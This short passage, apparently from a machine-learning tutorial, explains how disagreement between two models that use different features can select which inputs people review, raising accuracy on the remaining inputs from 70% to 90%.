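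Disagreement between two models can determine which inputs people review. Confidence can't do this in the two-feature example, because both models always have a confidence of 0.7. But if people review the half of the inputs on which the models predict different classes, the models' answers on the other half are right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for each model on all inputs. This works because the models use different information, unlike the two copies in *One Model, Two Precisions*, whose disagreement added little.
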